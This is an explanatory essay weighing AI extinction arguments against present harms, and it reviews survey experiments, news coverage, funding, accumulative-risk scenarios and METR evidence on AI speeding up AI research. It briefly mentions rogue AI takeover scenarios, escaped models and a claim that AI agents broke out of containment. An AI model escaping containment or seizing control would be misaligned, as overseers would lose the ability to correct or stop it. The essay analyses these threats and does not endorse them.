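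Generative AI has added other harms. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had copied pirated books.

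Few of these harms required an advanced system, and none involved AI escaping anyone's control. A law that covered only the most powerful models would not have protected the Dutch parents or Williams. These cases are a good reason to have rules about how organizations use AI, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence.

The computer scientist Cal Newport worries about a different present harm, cyberattacks like the one on Hugging Face. If AI companies carry on as they are, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks this harm is entirely avoidable. After talking to people connected with the companies, he has come to believe that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. If he is right, belief in superintelligence does damage inside the laboratories as well as in public debate. But the same attack worries people who expect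 extinction, and a safeguard against one escaped model would probably be of some use against a more capable one.

### The argument from limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued that talk of extinction can distract from present harms because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a frightening idea can get far more attention than its likelihood warrants. Richards and colleagues did not want to stop research on extinction, but they objected to making it a global priority because that would take attention from surveillance, biased decisions, the effects of AI on workers and other problems that researchers have already documented.

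They also argued that rules for superintelligence could make other problems worse. To stop an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, a government might ban companies from releasing their models openly. But open release lets outsiders inspect a model and smaller firms compete with its developer, so the ban could hinder rules on transparency and monopoly.

Richards and colleagues claimed that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't establish this asymmetry by itself, since an hour that a legislator spends on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. Their claim also requires that work on present harms protect people against future ones. Some of this work does. Teaching people to recognize manipulation by today's chatbots might help against a more persuasive AI, and keeping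 AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons reduces both present and future risks. But fixing the Dutch tax authority's software would not have helped researchers learn how to align a superintelligence.

Their case also depends on their estimate of the danger. They thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because AI needs people to mine metals, build power plants and make chips, so an AI that killed those people would soon stop running. An economy that could do without people would take a long time to build, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step. If the danger is that small, almost any attention it gets is wasted. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is right, moving some attention toward it is sensible even if other work gets less. Evidence that extinction talk distracts people from present harms is therefore not enough to show that the talk should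 stop.

Lazar and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by asking why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't handle the AI we have. They thought the greatest risks of a technology come from people who use it to accumulate power and wealth. On this view, present harms test whether companies will obey rules and whether governments will enforce them. Even someone who fears extinction could accept this as a reason to start with present harms, provided there is time to deal with extinction risk afterwards.

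The charge that extinction talk shifts responsibility is partly about language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review evidence that people readily see intentions in things that have none. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described a scene of pursuit and conflict. Freire and colleagues add that a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to think of the program as a speaker. Phrases like "powerful digital minds" plausibly make AI seem more like a person too. It doesn't follow that they make people blame companies less, and Coxon blamed two companies by name in the same posts as his warning.

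Some critics treat the distraction as an established fact. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk: it diverts money and policy attention, helps dominant firms capture regulators, and persuades the public to accept present harms as the price of avoiding a future apocalypse. His example of the diverted resources is a chart of rising spending on AI research and development. But companies spent that money on building AI, and most of it probably had nothing to do with preventing extinction.

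The distraction argument includes at least four predictions. Extinction talk might make individuals worry less about present harms, push those harms out of the news, take money from research on them, or remove them from lawmakers' agendas. Any of these could happen without the others.

### What doomsday headlines do to individual concern

The best evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

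Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

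The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how each rating changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the P value, the chance of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

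| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction argument predicts. The exception is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter somewhat less, perhaps because losing a job seems minor just after reading about the end of humanity. But the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third study. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of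 roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second study is unlikely.

People in every group of the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. They thought both kinds would have about the same impact if they occurred. This is odd if existential harms include everyone's death, so perhaps they did not take the question literally.

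These experiments measured beliefs shortly after people had read five headlines. A decade of films, books and viral posts might have effects that five headlines do not. The ratings also did not force anyone to choose between dangers, because a person could give every one a high score. Two polls on the 2023 statement have the same problem, because respondents did not have to say what should get less attention. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023. In a 2024 survey with the same wording, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

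Institutions do have to choose between issues, because a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. An institution could drop biased software even if every voter stayed as worried about it as before. Richards and colleagues were writing mainly about regulators, researchers and funders, so Hoes and Gilardi tested only part of their argument. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does.

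A later experiment suggests that extinction warnings may have had too little effect to distract many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. The team works for communications and policy groups that want to mobilize the public, so it has an interest in learning what works, and perhaps also in finding that the usual approach doesn't. The test came ten months before Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, which shows that talk of extinction can get attention, though it is less clear whether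 it can hold it.

### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

Existential risks appear in a small share of news articles about AI, which suggests that they haven't pushed present harms out of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to identify the negative effects each article described, then sorted the effects into categories. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of articles and existential risks in 7.24%. Legal risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking also came up more often than existential risks, and only environmental risks came up less often.

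So even if every article about existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the effect on total coverage would have been small. But counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it identified, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. The sample also ends almost two years before the quarrel of September 2026, and a total for the whole period cannot show what journalists would have covered if nobody had mentioned extinction.

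Some present harms get little news coverage, but extinction talk may not be the reason. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examined coverage in six countries and found that outlets paid much less attention to risks from how people interact with AI, such as overreliance, than to socioeconomic and environmental risks. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. An outlet's politics may therefore have more influence than extinction talk on which present harms its readers hear about.

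*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that the harms of everyday chatbot use might be overlooked because they build up slowly and no one conversation clearly breaks a rule, whereas a catastrophe is a single event that people can picture. That would be true even without any talk of superintelligence. These slow harms would also still compete for attention with faulty welfare software and cloned voices, which make good news stories too.

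There is less evidence about funding. If the publicity about extinction in 2023 had diverted money from people who work on present harms, their grants should have shrunk, but some of them grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before extinction was in the news. The grants might also have been larger without that publicity. Still, they show no sign of the collapse in funding that a strong version of the argument implies.

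Marcus's estimate of nearly a billion dollars for the other side shows that it is well funded, but not where the money would otherwise have gone. Many donors who care about extinction might have spent it on pandemics or malaria. Competition for researchers is perhaps a more realistic worry, since a graduate student who spends five years on superintelligence can't spend them on labor markets. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes a popular argument within AI safety that the field should focus exclusively on existential risk because the stakes are highest, and objects that this neglects AI's effects on jobs, learning and the distribution of wealth.

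The critics' best evidence concerns governments. *Big bang, low bar* describes how existential risk from AI reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and how the editors of Nature responded by telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, existential risk clearly got more time than present harms. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers explained that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses, which is a reasonable division of labor only if those governments and bodies do the work.

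The American government followed a different pattern. Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. Bills are easy to introduce, so this shows only that these issues stayed on the agenda, not that anyone solved them.

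Overall, the evidence counts against the broad claim that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. Extinction may still displace other subjects in a particular meeting, grant program or research group that has room for only a few. Testing this would require comparing what the institution did before and after it began discussing extinction, which almost nobody has done.

### Ordinary harms that add up

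Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk, the familiar kind, is the risk of a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and interact, gradually weakening society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

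She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to connected systems, grows as they react and eventually pushes the whole past a tipping point. A small trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated trades. The danger comes from many systems whose effects reinforce one another, so no single AI system has to be powerful enough to threaten civilization.

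Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public discussion almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of the trust between citizens and governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organize a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier damage has left society unable to recover from a blackout it might otherwise have survived.

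Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Her reply explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 is a rather poor example, since most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered within a few years. Many people might also survive the collapse she describes, so her scenario supports a warning about existential risk much better than one about extinction.

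Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that in Kasirzadeh's scenario feedback only makes things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. When citizens in her account resist surveillance, for instance, governments respond with more of it. He makes the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. In practice, people who dislike what a technology is doing to them organize, strike, vote and pass laws. The American backlash against data centers is the sort of response Jedlička thinks these scenarios omit.

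Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict before anyone has built the systems people fear, so he doesn't claim that opposition makes the future safe. But his objection shows that accumulated harm need not keep growing. Whether it does depends on how well people notice the damage and respond to it, and Kasirzadeh herself lists the warning signs and thresholds as open problems.

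Some AI safety researchers have adopted the idea of accumulative risk. Grey and Segerie list it with decisive risk among their systemic risks, and count mass unemployment as one of its forms. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* uses it to argue that damage to jobs is an AI safety problem, because inequality and polarization could lead to much worse harm. Kasirzadeh concludes that the usual separation between social and existential risk is unsound, and that researchers should give the decisive and accumulative routes to catastrophe equal attention.

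Kasirzadeh is right that social harms and existential risks overlap. A person who fears the end of civilization has reason to care about propaganda and insecure power grids. But she acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications, and many documented harms probably have none. Robert Williams's arrest was an injustice whether or not it made society more fragile. If a regulator cared about such cases only as steps toward collapse, it would rank them near the bottom, which is what Gebru and Bender object to.

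With the idea of accumulative risk, people no longer have to argue about whether present harms can matter to humanity's survival, but they still have to decide which ones do and how to divide the money. Decisive and accumulative risks also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh wants central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international rules on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators watching for trouble in separate parts of society. She thinks governments can combine these, and in many areas they probably can. But a government that accepted her whole argument would still have to decide whether companies may release their strongest models openly, which might make a decisive catastrophe more likely but might also keep a few companies from accumulating too much power.

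## Has AI's progress been gradual?

AI's capabilities, people's use of it and its effects on society can change at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly predict use and effects, while people who fear a takeover mostly predict capabilities. Both camps can therefore collect supporting evidence for years without contradicting each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that organizations still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make important predictions about people, such as who will commit another crime. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and others from the group behind *AI 2027* replied that these organizations are the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions,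 mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The adopters that matter most to the *AI 2027* scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Little stops an AI company from using its newest model as soon as the model works, and its staff already know how to use it.

They also denied predicting a sudden break. Growth in their model is continuous, like the face of Mount Everest, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". If "gradual" means only that AI improves without jumps, nobody in this exchange disputes that its progress has been gradual.

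### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Most of the agreement between the *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what they call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until it gets close to that point, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't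 be built in a laboratory and would have to learn from long experience in the world, which limits how fast it could arrive. The *AI 2027* group sees current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* group |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI may reach top scores on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but high scores are weak evidence that it can do the job | The same, except that some benchmarks are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
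| Adoption | Slow, because organizations have to change first | Gradual in most industries, fast in AI companies, governments and armed forces |
| Effects on society | On the scale of industrialization, but spread over decades | At least as large as the internet's, and soon afterwards larger than those of any earlier technology |

The two groups make similar predictions about the world before strong AGI. A year of slow AI adoption in hospitals or law firms is consistent with both views, and so is a record score on a benchmark. The best evidence for deciding between the views is how much AI speeds up AI research.

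### What AI can do

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI on paid work rather than exam questions. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, product designs, architectural plans and data analyses. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Its older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

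That is very fast progress, although a pass mark can exaggerate it. A design that is almost good enough counts as a failure, so a model that improves steadily will seem to improve suddenly when much of its work reaches the pass mark at once. The projects are also self-contained and don't involve calming an anxious client or waiting for a permit. Fable still failed more than half of them, which matters to a customer who can't predict which ones it will fail.

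In late 2026, AI helped to settle three famous problems in mathematics, a field where a computer can check the answer. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The proof built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI has been arguing over credit with others who were working on the problem. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

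These results came quickly, but small steps led up to them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks the last decade's progress into three kinds of growth. Each year a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms have made each calculation about 3 times as effective. Multiplying these gives about 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year, or a thousandfold in three years. The gains in algorithms came largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. People who call AI an incremental advance are therefore right about how engineers make progress, but we can't infer from this how far that progress will go.

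The most widely quoted measure of AI's progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic's Claude models could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Taken alone, these three figures show growth slowing, from a factor of about 22 in the first year to a factor of 8 in the second, so the case for acceleration depends on the longer trend. Anthropic also says the models can "reliably" complete these tasks, which is a generous description of a success rate of about 50%.

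Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises the more serious objection that real work is messier than most of METR's tasks. On the messiest half of the tasks, no model in METR's study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models were weaker than today's, but the criticism is still a good one, because a company that wants to replace a programmer needs the messy work done too. METR is also running out of hard enough tests. It told Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview was near the upper end of what it could measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

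### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, is already partly under way at AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In one routine test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

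Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eight times the code is almost certainly not eight times the productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then under standard economic assumptions each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For example, if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would produce twice the research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he makes a big assumption about quality.

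Employees' own estimates are even less dependable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey at the company, partly because its research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools while experienced programmers worked on their own projects. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be as bad at judging their own speed.

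*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is METR's best attempt to measure the acceleration from outside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. Using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, they estimate that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

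METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. This counts against the suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview's jump in capability might have come simply from the model being unusually large, in which case progress could slow again with later models.

The estimate is fragile, however. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to other work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion and have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. METR reported the redactions openly and received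 no payment from Anthropic for the study.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

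By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment in its organization. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

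A measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview, especially from an executive with models to sell. But both could be true, because AI might have become useful to DeepMind's researchers only recently, or might be sustaining a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed. DeepMind's report at least shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without progressing noticeably faster, which is a reason to distrust any argument that predicts an intelligence explosion from the amount of code AI writes alone.

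Whether the loop runs away depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next one. A simple equation shows the possibilities:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is AI's capability, t is time, dA/dt is how fast capability is growing, and k is a constant. If p is 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If p is less than 1, perhaps because good ideas get harder to find, the percentage shrinks as AI improves. If p is more than 1, the percentage rises as AI improves, and A reaches infinity on a particular date. This last case is called hyperbolic growth, and the idea of a technological "singularity" comes from it. Genewein and colleagues discuss this case. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so they expect shortages and other frictions would eventually bend the curve into an S shape. They don't know at what level of capability this would happen.

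METR's estimate cannot determine p. A useful new tool might raise k once, leaving growth exponential but at a faster rate. Over twelve months, this would look much like the start of a runaway loop. Somebody would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly, preferably at several companies, to see whether it keeps growing.

Narayanan expects the loop to stall because AI lacks judgment about which research is worth doing. Anthropic agrees that this is the largest remaining gap, but has some evidence that it is closing. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase is more interesting than either percentage, because Anthropic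 deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly and used an AI as the judge, so the result isn't evidence that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's had. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

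Revenue from AI doesn't measure how much customers gain from it. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms were using AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

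This is the lag that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Firms have bought AI tools but have not yet reorganized their work around them. The executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adaptation is slow, the answers should not change much in a few months.

The evidence on jobs is mixed and somewhat older. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours after two years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Interest rates and cuts at technology companies may explain some of that decline. If AI explains the rest, it first affected employment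 by reducing the hiring of beginners, which requires much less reorganization than replacing experienced staff.

However, slow adoption in the wider economy does little to show which camp is right, since *AI 2027* predicted it too. Adoption inside AI companies is more informative, and it has been very fast. In about fifteen months, Anthropic's engineers went from writing nearly all of their code themselves to writing less than a fifth of it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Narayanan said in July that adaptation had not really started even in software engineering. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't seem true of Anthropic.

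Falling prices may also shorten the lag elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. If costs keep falling fourfold each year, the $15 million of computing behind the Navier–Stokes proof would cost about $3,700 in six years. Organizations still have to fit cheap AI into their work, but more people can afford to experiment with it, including people who work on their own.

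### Scoring the predictions

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two forecasts that critics now call false. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams with simple tools. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests people and AI on the same questions, found in 2026 that language models had overtaken the median member of the public. The models were still about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record, but the institute's straight-line projection had them catching up in mid-2027. The essay's forecast now looks doubtful, but it has not failed yet, and it would fail only if AI clearly outperformed trained humans rather than matched them.

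They made the same forecast about persuading people to act against their own interests. Critics often cite a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. But the debates were about political and social questions, such as school uniforms, and people lost nothing by agreeing with GPT-4. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a closer test the same year. They paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or a Claude model tried to talk them into particular answers, some of them wrong. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, even though the humans earned bonuses for success, and the people it misled lost money. The human persuaders were not professionals and the sums were small,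 so the result weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it.

The joint statement with the *AI 2027* group also contains predictions, and its forecast about benchmarks is on course. AI has already mastered CORE-Bench, for example, a test that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to create, in which models must reproduce the results of published research. Scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. Other predictions are still open, such as the suggestion that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

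Both groups also signed a forecast that in early 2029, AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". This has arguably been proved wrong more than two years early, at least for mathematics. People still choose many of the problems, and the Navier–Stokes proof relied on a human approach, so a strict reader could say that AI has not yet discovered anything independently. But few readers of the forecast in November 2025 would have expected AI to settle several of the most famous open problems in mathematics within about a year. The *AI 2027* group agreed with that set of forecasts "only barely", and has since moved its dates for advanced AI much closer.

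Aaronson thinks the skeptics no longer deserve this much patience. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and his most conservative colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems, and both have now happened. He accuses the skeptics of running a "neverending shell game", in which each achievement stops counting once AI manages it and the next one becomes the real test. His own rule is to ask whether the news of the past few weeks, sent back to 2006, would have looked like the start of the singularity, and he is sure it would.

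His charge is fair against anyone who named a test, watched AI pass it and then named another without explaining what was wrong with the first. But the people of 2006 may have chosen a bad test. Many researchers once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the best humans at chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without it in 1997, so it was reasonable to change the test. Success in mathematics may also be possible without general intelligence, since a computer can check a proof as it can score a game. Much of the world's work has no such check, so an AI that can settle a century-old conjecture might still be poor at running a small restaurant.

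Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that benchmarks and laboratory breakthroughs would not count against their view, so the fault Aaronson describes is not quite theirs. The problem is that very little would count against it. Narayanan once told an interviewer that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is the right kind of commitment, although "worked" leaves room for argument about how often such an assistant may fail. In his July 2026 keynote he made an exception for recursive self-improvement, but he gave no number that METR or anyone else could check. It would help to know how large a gain in speed he would require, if a doubling at one company isn't enough.

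### When slow diffusion is reassuring

AI's capabilities can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, has probably not changed how anyone designs a pump. Different things limit the two kinds of progress. An AI company needs chips, electricity and problems on which it can score a model's attempts, and it can often learn within hours whether a change has worked. Most other organizations have to change how people work, which takes longer.

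Slow diffusion is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Mass unemployment, growing dependence on AI, and many forms of gradual disempowerment require many organizations to use the technology, so slow diffusion gives people years to notice the damage and object. Christiano's takeover scenario, by contrast, could begin once a single AI company had adopted the technology, and AI companies adopt it fastest. A thief could also steal a model and use it to attack power stations before the public had adopted it.

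Slow diffusion can even make some dangers worse. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its program for finding weaknesses in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Repair is now the harder part of defense, because people can't fix the vulnerabilities fast enough. Every organization that runs the software has to install the repairs, which busy or careless administrators may delay, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

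Slow diffusion still limits what a runaway system could seize. If people have not put AI in charge of factories, weapons or farms, controlling the AI does not mean controlling those things. But many of them already run on computers connected to the internet. Electric power spread slowly partly because someone had to build lines to each factory, whereas AI can use the internet, which took decades to build but already exists.

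## Can ordinary safeguards keep advanced AI under control?

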